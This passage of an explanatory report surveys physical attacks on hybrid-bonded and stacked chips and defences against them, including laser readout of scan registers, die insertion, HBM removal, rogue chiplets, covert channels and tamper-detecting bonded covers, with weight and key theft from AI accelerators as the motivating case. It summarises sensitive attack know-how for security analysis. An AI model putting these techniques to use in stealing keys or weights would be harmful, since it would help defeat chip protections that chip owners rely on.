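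Kiyan and colleagues then showed that locking the test mode may come too late. Their attacker works for a company that tests chips and can use the scan chains on some copies before anyone locks them. The attacker compares the chain's output when the chip stores different known values to learn which position in the chain holds the target data. They find the registers by using a laser to map everything that switches at the test clock's frequency. To identify the right register, they shift a single 1 along the chain to the target position, stop the clock and compare the image with one in which every register holds 0.

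Once the attacker has located a register, they no longer need the scan chain. The register is in the same place on every chip of that model, so they can aim the laser at it and read it during normal operation, even on chips with the test mode locked. Scrambling the chain's contents doesn't help much either, since the researchers could work out the scrambling from the registers' positions and values.

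These demonstrations used single dies that were old or simple. One was a USB chip on a 250-nanometre process with 2,100 scan registers. Its silicon was about 300 micrometres thick, and the researchers did not have to thin it. The other was a 60-nanometre FPGA on which they had built a locked chain of six registers. A modern processor may have millions of registers in many parallel chains, with circuits that compress the data on the way in and out. Its registers are also much smaller and closer together, so a laser spot covers several of them. The method for finding registers would still narrow the search, and the search was the slow part on the VU9P.

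To reach the buried dies of a stack, an attacker would need the test path itself, and nobody appears to have published an attack through the test path of a commercial stack. However, *IEEE 1838 compliant scan encryption and integrity for 2.5/3D ICs* warns that the chiplets' test circuits form a network that an attacker could use to read or alter messages on the serial path. One danger is a hostile chiplet in the stack, which would handle test traffic meant for its neighbours. The paper proposes encrypting the scan data and checking it for tampering. This adds less than 1% to the area of designs with more than 5 million gates, and less than 1% to the test time of typical designs.

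Slpsk (2026), in *TREEHOUSE*, proposes adding a security module and scan protection to the test circuitry of stacks whose layers come from several vendors and foundries. Both schemes are untested against attacks on real stacks. Encrypting the serial path would keep outsiders and neighbouring dies from using it, but the registers must still hold unencrypted data while the chip works, and a laser may be able to read them on the top die.

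## Inserting or replacing a die

An attacker can use needles, lasers and ion beams without opening the joint between two dies. To alter or replay the data crossing the joint, however, the attacker has to put a device in the path, which in a stack usually means opening the joint and closing it again with the device inside. Solder allows this in principle because it can be remelted, but a finished hybrid bond doesn't melt at any temperature the chip could survive.

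### What an inserted device needs

To place a device between two dies, an attacker has to do four things:

1. Open the joint without ruining either die.
2. Obtain a thin device with contacts on both faces, matching the die or interposer on each side, and vias to connect the faces.
3. Restore every contact the processor needs, including those for power.
4. Keep the signals' timing within what the receiving die accepts.

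An attacker can open microbumps by melting their solder, which is mostly tin and melts at a little over 200 °C, a temperature the chip already survived during assembly. The epoxy around the bumps doesn't melt, so the attacker has to soften or break it. Some of the tin combines with copper to form compounds that melt only above 400 °C, so very small bumps may have little ordinary solder left to melt.

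The device is also feasible to make, because a slab of silicon with contacts 40 micrometres apart on both faces is much like an ordinary interposer, which many factories can produce.

Restoring the contacts is harder. If an attacker inserts a device under one die of a chip like the VU9P, on a link with 17,280 wires, each wire passes through two new joints, making 34,560 in all. For a 90% chance that every joint works, no more than about 3 in a million can fail. Spare wires would allow a higher failure rate, but SemiAnalysis reports that below a pitch of 25 micrometres each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and open connections become much more likely, even in a factory.

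Timing constraints are looser. Deric and colleagues explain that links between dies send the clock along with the data, and the receiving die adjusts to the clock that arrives. The link might therefore keep working if the device delayed both equally. Memory also has to respond within a fixed number of clock cycles, but an attacker who controls the machine may be able to gain time by running it more slowly.

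No published work appears to show such a device operating between two dies inside a package.

### Why a finished bond stays closed

Engineers measure bond strength by the energy needed to separate each square metre of bonded surface. For plasma-treated silicon dioxide, typical values are well under 1 joule just after contact and around 2 joules after heating to 200–300 °C. Splitting a silicon crystal along its weakest plane takes about 2.5 joules per square metre.

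These energies are tiny. At 2 joules per square metre, separating a die of one square centimetre takes 0.2 millijoules, about enough to lift a one-gram paperclip two centimetres. The hard part is keeping the crack in the joint. When the joint is nearly as strong as the silicon around it, the crack is likely to spread into one of the dies, especially since the insulators in a modern die's wiring can be fragile. The copper pads have also fused and would have to tear.

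More heating generally strengthens the bond. Melting the copper would take 1,085 °C, and the chip's wiring would fail well below that temperature. Acid that dissolves silicon dioxide would have to seep in from the edge through millimetres of joint, and it would also attack the insulator in the wiring.

The bond is weak at first, so manufacturers can correct mistakes before it strengthens. Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* describes two ways to remove a badly placed die. In one, a thin blade starts the separation at the edge of the die, and in the other, a metal stud glued to the back pulls the die off. The manufacturer can then bond a replacement in the usual way. According to Adeia, a die can be removed for up to seven days if kept at room temperature, or for a month or more at −20 °C, because cold slows the reaction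 that strengthens the bond. Adeia reports that 95 to 100% of the reworked test structures passed electrical tests, about the same as after a first bonding.

Adeia says that after the final heating, nobody can separate the dies without damaging them. The statement is more credible because the company licenses the technology and has an interest in presenting rework as easy. Every processor on sale has been through that heating, so the rework process is no use to someone who buys one.

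Instead of splitting the bond, an attacker could grind the upper die off one processor and the lower die off another, polish the exposed surfaces, and bond a new device between the remaining dies. The grinding would have to stop within a layer of pads only a micrometre or two deep, across the whole die. Each attempt would destroy two processors and any key stored in the dies that were ground away, though not a model's weights. Nobody appears to have published an attempt.

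### One square millimetre at a 6-micrometre pitch

A link that covers 1 square millimetre, with contacts 6 micrometres apart, has about 27,800 contacts. A device inserted between the dies would need that many pads on each face, or about 55,600 in total, to connect to both. The attacker could leave out the dummy pads, but only after identifying them. Even then, such a link might carry roughly 14,000 signals, which would need about 28,000 good joints.

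If the pads are half as wide as the pitch, they are 3 micrometres across with 3-micrometre gaps between them. A sideways error of 1 micrometre would leave square pads touching across two-thirds of their area and narrow the gap to the next pad to 2 micrometres. The practical tolerance is therefore somewhat under a micrometre, consistent with the sub-micrometre alignment that Adeia says the process requires. The device also has to sit straight, because on a die 10 millimetres wide, a rotation of 0.008 degrees moves the corners 1 micrometre out of place.

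The vias inside the device also limit its thickness. At this pitch a via can be perhaps 2 micrometres wide. If it can be ten times as deep as it is wide, the silicon can be only about 20 micrometres thick, less than half the thickness of an HBM core die. The attacker would have to handle silicon this thin and bond it twice without trapping a particle. A particle that left a gap 200 micrometres wide would disconnect about 870 contacts.

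Only a foundry, an advanced packaging plant or one of a few research institutes could do this. Fraunhofer IZM, a German research institute for chip packaging, worked on such joints from 2022 to 2025 with Bosch, the chipmaker X-FAB and other partners. The project aimed for a pitch of 10 micrometres, and most of its demonstrators used processes for 300-millimetre wafers. Fraunhofer IZM's researchers write that for dies more than 20 millimetres across, the surfaces have to be extremely flat and parallel, and even the smallest deviation can cause considerable losses.

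They also say it is crucial to know in advance what each supplier's parts look like. An attacker starts with a finished processor that has been heated, has epoxy and solder on it, and was never meant to go back into a bonding machine. A rented failure-analysis laboratory could prepare and inspect such a part but wouldn't normally have the equipment to bond it again. A government with its own chip plant might manage it after much practice, though persuading someone at the original factory would probably be cheaper.

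### Taking off a whole memory stack

Replacing a die is simpler than inserting one because the attacker has only one joint to restore and the new part needs contacts on only one face. But the new part must also perform the old one's functions, so replacing a compute die would mean copying much of the processor. Memory is a better candidate because HBM follows published standards. A rogue memory stack would receive a model's weights when the model is loaded, though the attacker would still need someone to design and build memory that works at full speed.

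The Google team showed a form of replacement when it ground the memory off a phone processor and attached a new chip, at a pitch of 210 micrometres. For HBM, the best evidence comes from smuggling. US rules have restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024, but when the memory is packaged with a processor, the restriction generally depends on the processor's performance. In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that an older generation of HBM was reaching China packaged beside a cheap 16-nanometre die, and that buyers could then remove the HBM by melting the solder.

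The president of Faraday Technology, the Taiwanese company they named, said it was impossible to recover HBM in this way, and the company denied breaking export rules. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar trade in newer memory. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* relays reports that workshops in Shenzhen heat the packages until the solder melts, lift off the HBM3E and sell it for about $4,000 a stack. Heating the packages too much or too fast can warp or crack the memory, and failure rates are high.

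These accounts make it likely that solder joints under HBM can sometimes be opened with the memory intact, but they give much less evidence of how often. TechRadar notes that The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no failure rates, and most of the later coverage repeats that one report. The trade's profitability doesn't show that most attempts succeed, either. A stack sold for several hundred dollars in China a year earlier, and if a smuggler's costs are still near that level, the trade could be profitable even if four stacks in five broke.

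The packages may also have been easier to open than ordinary ones. Patel and colleagues suspected that the packager of the earlier shipments used weak solder with a low melting point so that the memory would come off easily. A Russian summary of The Information's report, *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), says brokers also sell chips taken from old Nvidia accelerators. Those accelerators weren't designed to come apart, so they would be better evidence, but the summary doesn't explain how the chips were removed or how many survived.

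An attacker who wants to replace or intercept memory also needs the processor to survive, but the workshops throw the processors away. The reports also don't show that anyone can separate the dies within a memory stack, since each stack comes off in one piece. Hybrid bonding inside the stack would therefore not affect the workshops' trade, as long as the bottom of the stack was still soldered to the package.

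### A rogue die from the assembler

The company that bonds a stack doesn't have to reopen it to tamper with it, because it has the dies, the contact layout and the bonding machine before any joint is made. Halder and Ray, in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs*, warn that a dishonest assembler could change the connections through TSVs or add hidden circuitry. The change would be hard to find in the finished stack, because its inner layers are hard to inspect without destroying them. They also point out that a malicious circuit could pass the tests each die goes through before stacking by staying dormant until it met conditions that only occur in a working stack, such as a certain temperature. These are arguments about what could happen, not experimental results.

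Adeia's rework window matters more for an insider than for an outside attacker. For up to seven days after a die is placed, an insider with the right tools could remove it and bond another in its place. If reworked joints really perform like new ones, an electrical test of the joints wouldn't reveal the swap.

The insider still has to obtain a rogue die. Designing one that does the original's job takes a large team and access to the layout, which the assembler may not have. Inserting a thin extra die between two genuine ones requires less knowledge of their internal circuits, but it makes the stack thicker and adds another row of joints that an X-ray or a cross-section might reveal. A company that both makes the dies and stacks them, as TSMC can, has the greatest opportunity, but it would gain little by inserting a separate die because it could add the circuitry to an existing one.

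Splitting the work between companies is one response. In the project that Fraunhofer IZM describes, factories in different countries make the parts and a trusted plant in Germany assembles them, so no supplier can work out the whole system from its own part. One demonstrator was a pair of hybrid-bonded wafers with encrypted memory. This protects against a dishonest foundry but depends completely on an honest assembler.

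### What a rogue chiplet can learn from legal messages

A hostile chiplet can also do harm without breaking any of the system's rules. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with GETXspy, an attack that exploits cache coherence, the system that stops one processor core from using an outdated copy of data that another core has changed. Before a core writes to an address, it asks for exclusive ownership with a message called GETX, and the other cores discard their copies. In some designs this request goes to every chiplet, so a hostile one can see which addresses the others are about to write to.

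GETXspy uses this to leak data. A spy program on one chiplet writes to chosen addresses so that the sequence of requests encodes a secret. Hidden circuitry in a second chiplet monitors the requests and decodes them. The program and its requests stay within their permissions, so a system that only checks who may read or write each address does not detect the leak.

The channel reached up to 4.22 megabits per second on a simulated processor with eight chiplets of eight cores each. At that speed, a 256-bit key would take about 60 microseconds to leak, and a terabyte of model weights would take about 22 days. But the spy program must already have access to the secret. Without that program, the rogue chiplet can observe only which addresses its victim writes to, which may reveal something about the victim's activity but not the data itself.

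Chacon and colleagues proposed stopping the attack in an active interposer, because all traffic between chiplets has to pass through it. The interposer can also be made on an old manufacturing process, so a trusted factory could plausibly produce it even if the chiplets came from elsewhere.

The successor to this work, *2.5D Root of Trust*, published in June 2026, describes two kinds of guard. Transaction monitors check every read and write against a list of the addresses each chiplet may use and block anything not on it. They can also stop particular values, such as a key, from being written to shared memory. But they can't interpret coherence messages, so the interposer also contains coherence checkers. Some check requests as they enter from the chiplets. Others sit beside the memory controllers and remove broadcasts to chiplets that aren't allowed to access the address, so a rogue chiplet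 never receives them.

The paper also describes a more aggressive attack that the checkers are meant to stop. Malicious circuitry picks an address by watching the traffic, requests exclusive ownership of it, collects the replies from the other chiplets and then overwrites the memory at that address, which its chiplet had no permission to use.

On a simulated 64-core system, the checkers reduced performance by about 4% on average. The secured design used 3.2% less power than an unsecured one with a passive interposer, but it also had network routers and voltage regulators moved into its interposer, so the saving doesn't show that security adds no power overhead.

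The attack carries over to hybrid-bonded stacks more easily than the defence does. GETXspy depends on the messages that the dies exchange, which are the same whether solder or copper carries them. The defence needs a trusted component between the dies, and *2.5D Root of Trust* explicitly excludes TSV stacks and face-to-face bonding. In a face-to-face pair, signals pass directly from one die to the other, so the trusted component would have to be inside one of the two dies.

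A stack on an active base die is closer to the original idea. The dies on top have to communicate through the base, so the base could check their messages. It would have to come from a trusted factory that can also prepare surfaces for hybrid bonding, and fewer factories can do that than can make an ordinary interposer. The checks also need messages with an address and a sender. Many hybrid-bonded links carry raw connections between parts of a processor, such as those to the extra cache memory in AMD's V-Cache. A rogue memory die there would receive the data it was supposed to store, so a permission check would not stop it. Encrypting the data before it left the processor die would protect it.

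An assembler willing to plant a rogue die could also plant a rogue base or interposer, so this defence works against dishonest chiplet makers but not against dishonest assemblers.

### Recognising the right die

Another defence is to make each die check its neighbours. Deric and Holcomb designed their fingerprint of wire delays partly to catch die swapping. Engineers call this type of fingerprint a physical unclonable function, or PUF, because nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same random variations. According to their abstract, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Delay based PUF for chiplets to verify system integrity*, the fingerprints of any two chips differed by at least 686 picoseconds in total, more than five times the largest difference between two readings of the same chip. A threshold between those two values would have correctly separated all the chips they tested.

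Hybrid bonds remove the long wire whose delay the scheme measures. A copper joint 5 micrometres tall and 3 wide has a resistance of about a hundredth of an ohm, so it adds almost no delay. The remaining delay comes from the transistors at each end and the wiring inside the dies. These still vary at random, and small transistors usually vary more, in relative terms, than large ones, so a swapped die should still change the fingerprint. An inserted device that amplified the signals would probably delay each one by several picoseconds, whereas repeat readings on the VU9P typically differ by about 0.5 picoseconds. Delay sensing could therefore be more useful against insertion than it was against lasers, but nobody seems to have tested it on a hybrid-bonded stack.

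Monfared and colleagues check a neighbouring chiplet without using its signal wires. Their sensor measures the impedance of the power network, which is how much the supply voltage changes when a circuit draws current. Chiplets on the same interposer share parts of this network, so replacing or altering one can change what another measures. The dies in a stack also share power connections, and an extra die would need power or at least add metal to the network. The method is therefore a good candidate for hybrid-bonded parts, although the published framework was for chiplets on an interposer.

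A secret key in each die is a more familiar way to prove identity. It would catch a replacement that lacked the key. It alone wouldn't catch an inserted device, which could pass the questions and answers between two genuine dies and read everything else that crossed the link. Encrypting the link with the same keys would protect the data but would take up some silicon area.

A fingerprint only lets a die detect changes since an earlier measurement, such as the first reading in the scheme that MITRE patented. If the assembler inserted a rogue die before that reading, every later check would pass. Comparing the stack's delays with those of a trusted sample wouldn't solve this, because delays vary randomly between genuine stacks, which is also why they make good fingerprints. Impedance might allow such a comparison if it is similar enough across genuine stacks, and a buyer could then dismantle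 a few of the sample stacks to check that they were genuine.

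## Leakage that needs no contact

A chip leaks information even if nobody touches its wires. Each transistor draws a pulse of current when it switches, which produces heat and a magnetic field. Such an effect is called a side channel when it reveals something about the data or the work being done. Some researchers argue that stacking hides side channels, because wiring and silicon cover the sensitive die and the other dies add noise. But stacking also moves the dies closer together, so a signal leaking from one travels a shorter distance to the next.

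### The shielding claim

Tezzaron, which made stacked chips, gave an early version of the claim in *3D-ICs and Integrated Circuit Security* (2008). The paper is mostly about reverse engineering, which means working out a chip's design by taking it apart, but it also covers voltage imaging, which records the changing voltages in a running chip as a kind of video. Tezzaron accepted that imaging would still be of some use on a stack, but expected the wiring layers to produce overlapping pictures, and the silicon and bonding material to blur and weaken the signal. The paper doesn't discuss heat or power use as sources of leakage and reports no measurements.

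Gu and colleagues extended the argument to heat and radiation in a paper they first presented in 2016. They wrote that a stack's layers complicate whatever radiates out of it, and that the upper dies shield the temperature pattern of the middle dies. They also proposed adding circuits that generate noise. Knechtel and colleagues were more cautious in 2019, writing that every electronic device inevitably gives off side-channel signals. They proposed protecting two dies with a purpose-built metal shield around them, and didn't claim that stacking alone would be enough.

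*Thermal-aware 3D Design for Side-channel Information Leakage* (Gu, Stow and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group as the 2016 paper, simulates the noise generators. A controller turns on small heaters whenever part of the processor cools below a threshold, which hides the quiet periods. The leakage score measures how closely changes in temperature followed changes in activity, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Over fifteen test programs, the average score fell from 0.39 at the weakest setting to about 0 at the strongest, which used up to 5.7% extra power. For some programs, a moderate amount of added heat made the leakage worse. The improvement came from the heaters, which a designer could also put in a flat chip.

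*On Mitigation of Side-Channel Attacks in 3D ICs* (Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2017) is a better test of what stacking itself does. It simulates two dies stacked face-to-back under a heatsink and compares each die's power map with its temperature map. The average correlation over six designs was 0.35 in the lower die and 0.73 in the upper one. Squaring these figures suggests that power explains about 12% of the temperature pattern in the lower die and 53% in the upper.

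The buried die leaked less through heat, but the design software had placed the blocks that use the most power in the upper die, where they are easier to cool. Large differences in power make a clearer heat pattern. Vias also affect this leakage because they carry heat between the dies. Many regularly spaced TSVs raised the correlation, while a few irregular ones lowered it. When Knechtel and Sinanoglu rearranged the blocks and added dummy vias to reduce leakage, the lower die's average correlation fell only from 0.35 to 0.32, and the slowest signal paths became about 10% slower.

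Shielding by other dies also works best against someone observing from outside. Processors contain temperature sensors that software can often read, and no other die separates these sensors from the circuits around them. The current for the whole stack enters through the package's power contacts, so an owner can measure the total on the circuit board no matter how many dies cover the sensitive one.

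The other dies add noise to that total. If their noise is ten times as strong as the measurement noise, the attacker has to average about a hundred times as many runs to remove it. That may protect a chip that limits how often it uses a key. It's weaker protection against an owner who controls the software and can leave the other dies idle.

### Paths that get shorter

Many of the measured speeds come from covert channels, in which a program or circuit that can see a secret deliberately signals it to one that can't. The sender might run heavy computations to send a 1 and stay idle to send a 0. Because the sender cooperates, these speeds tend to overstate how fast an attacker could learn secrets from a victim that leaks by accident.

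Heat is a slow way to send data because the silicon has to warm up and cool down for every bit. Knechtel and Sinanoglu cite an experiment on ordinary Intel Xeon processors in which two programs taking turns on one core communicated at up to 12.5 bits per second. Stacking should make this faster. Miketic, Dhananjay and Salman (2023), in *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems*, review a study in which cores on different layers exchanged 200 bits per second with an error rate below 1%. In that study, stacking made the channel up to 3.4 times as fast as on a flat chip.

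In the same study, an extra layer between the sender and receiver didn't block the channel. In a stack with TSVs, it made the channel 10% faster because the taller stack ran hotter. A busy program on the layer below the receiver halved the rate to 100 bits per second. Moving the two cores so that neither lay above the other cut the rate by up to 58% in stacks with TSVs. These results appear to come from a model, since the four-layer processor was a version of Intel's Haswell, which Intel sold as a flat chip.

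Shared power wiring can carry data much faster. When a circuit draws more current, the supply voltage drops slightly for everything connected to the same wiring. In *Reading Between the Dies*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer used this to send data between the dies of the VU9P, the FPGA that Deric and colleagues later probed with a laser. They tested five boards, one in their laboratory and four in Amazon's and Huawei's clouds.

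The sender was thousands of ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch continuously, on one die, and the receiver was 25 more on another die. When the sender switched on, the voltage drop lengthened each cycle of the receiving oscillators by a few picoseconds, so they completed fewer cycles in a fixed time of 1 microsecond or less. The researchers sent each bit as a pair of readings, one with the sender on and one with it off, whose order distinguished a 0 from a 1. Comparing the two readings cancelled the effect of slow changes in temperature and voltage.

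This gave between 0.49 and 1.17 megabits per second, depending on the board, with over 99.9% accuracy. On the laboratory board, the researchers also varied how many of the eight groups of sending oscillators were on. Each pair of readings could then take 16 values and carry four bits, which raised the speed to 4.6 megabits per second at up to 97.6% accuracy. The channel also worked between the two outermost dies on the three boards where the researchers could test this.

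These measurements come from real devices, but the dies lie side by side on an interposer. The researchers also controlled both ends of the channel and left testing alongside other users' circuits for later. In a stack, the upper die usually gets its power through the lower one, so the two may share more power wiring than neighbouring dies on an interposer do, unless the designer gives each its own vias and supply.

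Giechaskiel and colleagues recommend separate supplies for dies that belong to different users, though they expect this to reduce speed and energy efficiency considerably. Separate supplies could also help an outside attacker. Miketic and colleagues point out that designers often place each chiplet's voltage regulator in the interposer, where an attacker could try to measure the sensitive chiplet's power without noise from the others. They propose this attack but haven't carried it out.

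Even separate packages can share a power path. In other experiments, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer sent data between unmodified FPGA boards on the same power supply unit, and from a graphics processor to an FPGA. Replacing solder with hybrid bonds would not stop this leakage.

### A chiplet that listens to its neighbour

Electric and magnetic coupling could leak data from one die to another without any shared wiring. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, published in May 2026, Di Natale and colleagues studied whether a radio chiplet could recover a key from the die facing it. They simulated every step and built no stacked part, although they call their validation experimental.

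The target was a small piece of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, in a 130-nanometre process. The circuit combined an 8-bit input with an 8-bit key by exclusive-or, then passed the result through an S-box, the table AES uses to replace one byte with another. The researchers simulated the supply current for each of the 256 possible inputs.

They recovered the key by differential power analysis. For every possible key, they predicted how many of the S-box's eight output bits would be 1 for each input, which is a rough guide to the current the circuit draws. The correct key's predictions matched the 256 current traces clearly better than the others did. Because the method attacks a key one byte at a time, an attacker has to test only 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses for a 16-byte (128-bit) AES key, instead of 2^128.

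Next, the researchers modelled the two dies in three dimensions to find out what the radio chiplet would pick up. The victim's power line was 1 millimetre long and 20 micrometres wide, and 20 micrometres of air separated the dies in the reported results. They tried two kinds of pickup on the second die:

- A metal plate 50 micrometres square, which couples to the power line through the electric field. It responded to changes in the current, so the researchers added up the successive samples to rebuild an approximation of the original trace. The attack then found the correct key.
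- A metal line 1 millimetre long, which also couples through the magnetic field. The researchers used this signal without correcting it, and the key stood out only at the end of the recording, when the S-box output changed.

The result shows that, under favourable conditions, coupling between dies can preserve enough information to identify a key byte. A real AES circuit may process all 16 bytes at once while the rest of the die also draws current. The model also left out the capacitors that smooth variations on supply lines, and it simplified the materials and wiring. Di Natale and colleagues say the coupling results prove only that some signal can leak from the supply line, and they urge caution about its strength and quality.

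An attacker also has to control a chiplet that contains an antenna or similar structure, and the victim has to repeat its operation with known inputs. Processors rarely contain such a chiplet now, although Di Natale and colleagues cite proposals for wireless links inside AI accelerators.

Hybrid bonding could strengthen this coupling. The capacitance between two facing conductors is inversely proportional to the distance between them. The silicon dioxide in a hybrid joint and the epoxy around microbumps have broadly similar electrical properties, so shrinking the gap from 20 micrometres, about the height of a microbump, to 5 micrometres would make the capacitance roughly four times as large. But the many grounded copper pads in the joint would block some of the field, and nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

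### A key or the whole stream

A wire between dies carries the data itself, while leakage gives only a faint, mixed trace of the work done on that data. The table compares how long different channels would take to move a 256-bit key and a terabyte of model weights. The HBM row assumes an HBM4 stack with 2,048 data connections, each running at 8 gigabits per second.

| Channel | Speed | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte | Evidence |
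|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, within one flat processor | 12.5 bits/s | 20 seconds | 20,000 years | Measured |
| Heat, between stacked layers | 200 bits/s | 1.3 seconds | 1,300 years | Apparently modelled |
| Shared power, between dies on an interposer | 4.6 megabits/s | 56 microseconds | 20 days | Measured |
| Wires from one HBM stack | 16 terabits/s | Almost instant | Half a second | Rated speed |

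Leakage is often enough to recover a key, because the key is the same in every operation and the attacker can collect as many recordings as the chip allows. An identity key may be especially exposed, because an owner can keep requesting signed attestations and choose part of what the chip signs. Placing the key in a buried die would stop a laser from reading it, but the circuits that use it would still draw current that the attacker could measure. The owner may need only an oscilloscope and access to the circuit board, which cost much less than the equipment for reading a joint. Chip designers can defend against these attacks by splitting a key into random parts, as with the masked wires earlier, so that no single part reveals it.

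Weights are much harder to extract than keys. In principle, the method that finds a key byte also works on a weight, because the processor combines both with inputs the attacker may know. But an accelerator does many thousands of multiplications at once. If 10,000 multipliers switch independently, each accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the variation in the current, and the attacker needs something like 10,000 times as many recordings as for one multiplier. The attacker also has to repeat the analysis for billions of weights. A planted covert channel would be faster, but at the speeds in the table it would still take weeks or centuries.

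If a customer's prompt passes through the chip only once, the attacker can't average repeated measurements. The attacker could still learn things such as when a job starts and how long it takes. Gu and colleagues cite research that used temperature readings to work out the order in which tasks ran. That could help a competitor find out how busy a machine is or roughly what kind of model it runs, but it wouldn't reveal what the customer wrote.

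Leakage can't alter or replay data, so it can't fully replace a device inserted between two dies. But an attacker who only wants to fake a machine's identity may not need the device, because the signing key is enough for that and leakage can reveal it.

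## Bonded layers that block or detect tampering

Hybrid-bonded dies are hard to separate, so a chip designer can use the same bonding to attach a protective cover. In a stack, the exposed back of the top die needs a cover most. Manufacturers sometimes bond a blank slab of silicon there to stiffen the die, and that slab could also block light or carry wiring that breaks when someone cuts into it.

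### Covers that don't come off

An attacker can grind or etch away ordinary packaging or a glued-on shield. Invensas, a bonding company now part of Adeia, filed a series of patent applications for covers that bond directly to the chip without glue. *Protective Elements for Bonded Structures* (Haba, DeLaCruz and colleagues, 2020) describes a small slab that carries a layer of very hard material, such as diamond or silicon carbide, within a few micrometres of the joint. Grinding through that layer would wear out the tool or damage the circuits just beneath.

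Bonding lets a manufacturer add a hard layer without overheating the chip. Depositing such materials can take 400 to 1,000 °C, and a finished chip shouldn't spend long above 300 or 400 °C. The manufacturer can instead make the layer on its own slab and bond it to the chip later at a lower temperature. *Wafer-Level Bonding of Obstructive Elements* (DeLaCruz and Katkar, 2020) proposes bonding a whole wafer of covers to a whole wafer of chips before cutting them up. This should be cheaper than placing covers one at a time, and the only added waste from a defective chip would be its cover.

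Hardness alone is a modest obstacle. Chipmakers already grind wafers with diamond wheels, which also cut silicon carbide, and an ion beam can remove materials of any hardness.

Other covers block light. A large, solid sheet of copper would strain the chip because copper expands much more than silicon when heated, so manufacturers usually limit metal to roughly 15 to 45% of each layer. *Optically Occlusive Protective Element for Bonded Structures* (2023) describes staggering copper strips over several layers, so that four layers with 25% coverage each, or three with 33%, together hide nearly everything below. Such a cover would also block the manufacturer's own laser microscopes when a customer returned a faulty part, although the designer could leave gaps over areas that hold nothing secret.

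### Wiring that breaks with the cover

An opaque cover works only while it is in place, so the filings also describe ways to make its removal obvious or destructive. Haba and colleagues propose a chain of conductors that runs back and forth between copper pads in the cover and the chip, so that removing the cover breaks the chain. If the chain is also part of the chip's power wiring, the circuit underneath loses power.

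A companion filing with the same title, *Protective elements for bonded structures*, deals with attackers who try to dissolve the joint. Chips normally contain layers of silicon nitride, which would stop many of the chemicals that dissolve silicon dioxide. The designer would leave openings in these layers near the sensitive circuits, so that a chemical that dissolved the joint would also destroy the insulation around the wiring. Extra-thick nitride layers could anchor the copper pads on both sides, so that pulling off the cover would tear out the wires attached to the pads.

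A careful attacker might instead drill a small hole with a focused ion beam. According to *Protective Semiconductor Elements for Bonded Structures* (2023), the beam can be so precise that the cover's resistance or capacitance hardly changes. The filing proposes placing the sensing layer far above the transistors, because ion-beam holes are wider at the top and so remove more of a distant layer. It suggests at least 20 micrometres, and 50 to 100 in some versions. By the earlier estimate for drilling through a die, a distance of 50 micrometres means a hole about 5 micrometres across. On the back of a die, the die's own silicon can provide this distance.

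The same filing describes building transistors into the cover using a cheap, older process. These transistors could send the chip a continuous encrypted timing signal that would change or stop if someone damaged them. They could also imitate sensitive circuits to waste an attacker's time.

Adeia's patent filings don't show that anyone manufactures these covers, because a patent doesn't require a product and Adeia makes its money from licensing. There is little sign that any have shipped. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) states that no countermeasure against attacks through the back of a chip was commercially available, which agrees with the German Research Foundation's account of optical and electron-beam attacks. However, neither source is a survey of products, and makers of secure chips may not advertise their defences.

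### A copper line on the back

Researchers at Kobe University and their partners built a protective layer into the chip's own silicon instead of bonding one on (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020, *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*). They thinned a wafer to 40 micrometres, etched trenches 10 micrometres deep into the back and filled them with copper. On each chip, the copper forms one line, 15 micrometres wide with 10-micrometre gaps, that winds across the whole back and connects to the front through vias. The chip was a 130-nanometre test part, 4 by 3 millimetres, that creates digital signatures.

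A current of less than 150 nanoamperes flows through the line. If someone cuts the line, the current stops, the voltage at one end rises, and a small memory circuit records the alarm. The detector takes up 300 square micrometres, or 0.0025% of the chip's area, not counting the vias, which sit under the existing connection pads. It also requires extra manufacturing steps on the back of the chip.

When the researchers cut the line with a green laser, the detector triggered an alarm immediately. They also touched the back with a needle while the chip ran, to pick up electrical noise that depends on the key. The revealing frequency stood out clearly on bare silicon. On a chip with the copper line, its power was 26.4 decibels lower, or about 1/440 as much. If the other noise stayed the same, an attacker who averages recordings would need about 440 times as many.

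Next, they aimed an infrared laser at the back, as an attacker would to flip bits. The copper blocked it completely, but light that entered through a gap still disturbed the silicon. The copper lines cover only 60% of the area they wind across, so the designer has to put the secret circuits directly under them. The researchers didn't test optical probing, but the copper should block that laser too, except at the gaps, where its spot would easily fit.

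An ion beam might also miss the copper entirely, since the hole it makes through 40 micrometres of silicon could be about 4 micrometres wide. Miki and colleagues expect finer lines to stop ion beams in future versions.

An attacker could also bridge two points on the line and then cut out the section between them. Miki and colleagues propose running dummy lines at the supply voltage alongside the real one, so that a bridge touching both would trigger the alarm. They argue that the spacing makes it very difficult to bridge the real line alone. That is probably true for an attacker using a needle or solder, but a focused ion beam can work at a finer scale than the 10-micrometre gap.

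### Measuring the power network

Mosavirik and Tajik's method needs no added layer. Circuits on the chip measure the impedance of the power network at many frequencies. The largest impedance peak usually comes from the inductance L of the package and the capacitance C of the die, which resonate at 1/(2π√(LC)). Removing a heatsink alters the peaks by changing the temperature and the electromagnetic surroundings, even though it doesn't disconnect anything from the network.

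They tested the method on a board with a 16-nanometre FPGA. They took 110 profiles of the untouched board and 110 more after each step of an attack: switching off the fan, removing it, removing the heatsink fins and removing the heat spreader. They repeated this at −5, 5, 25 and 45 °C. At 25 °C, two sets of readings from the untouched board, taken on different days, never differed by more than 2.12 milliohms. Every step of the attack was visible in the readings at all four temperatures, mainly between 100 kilohertz and 10 megahertz. The differences were smaller at 45 °C than at −5 °C.

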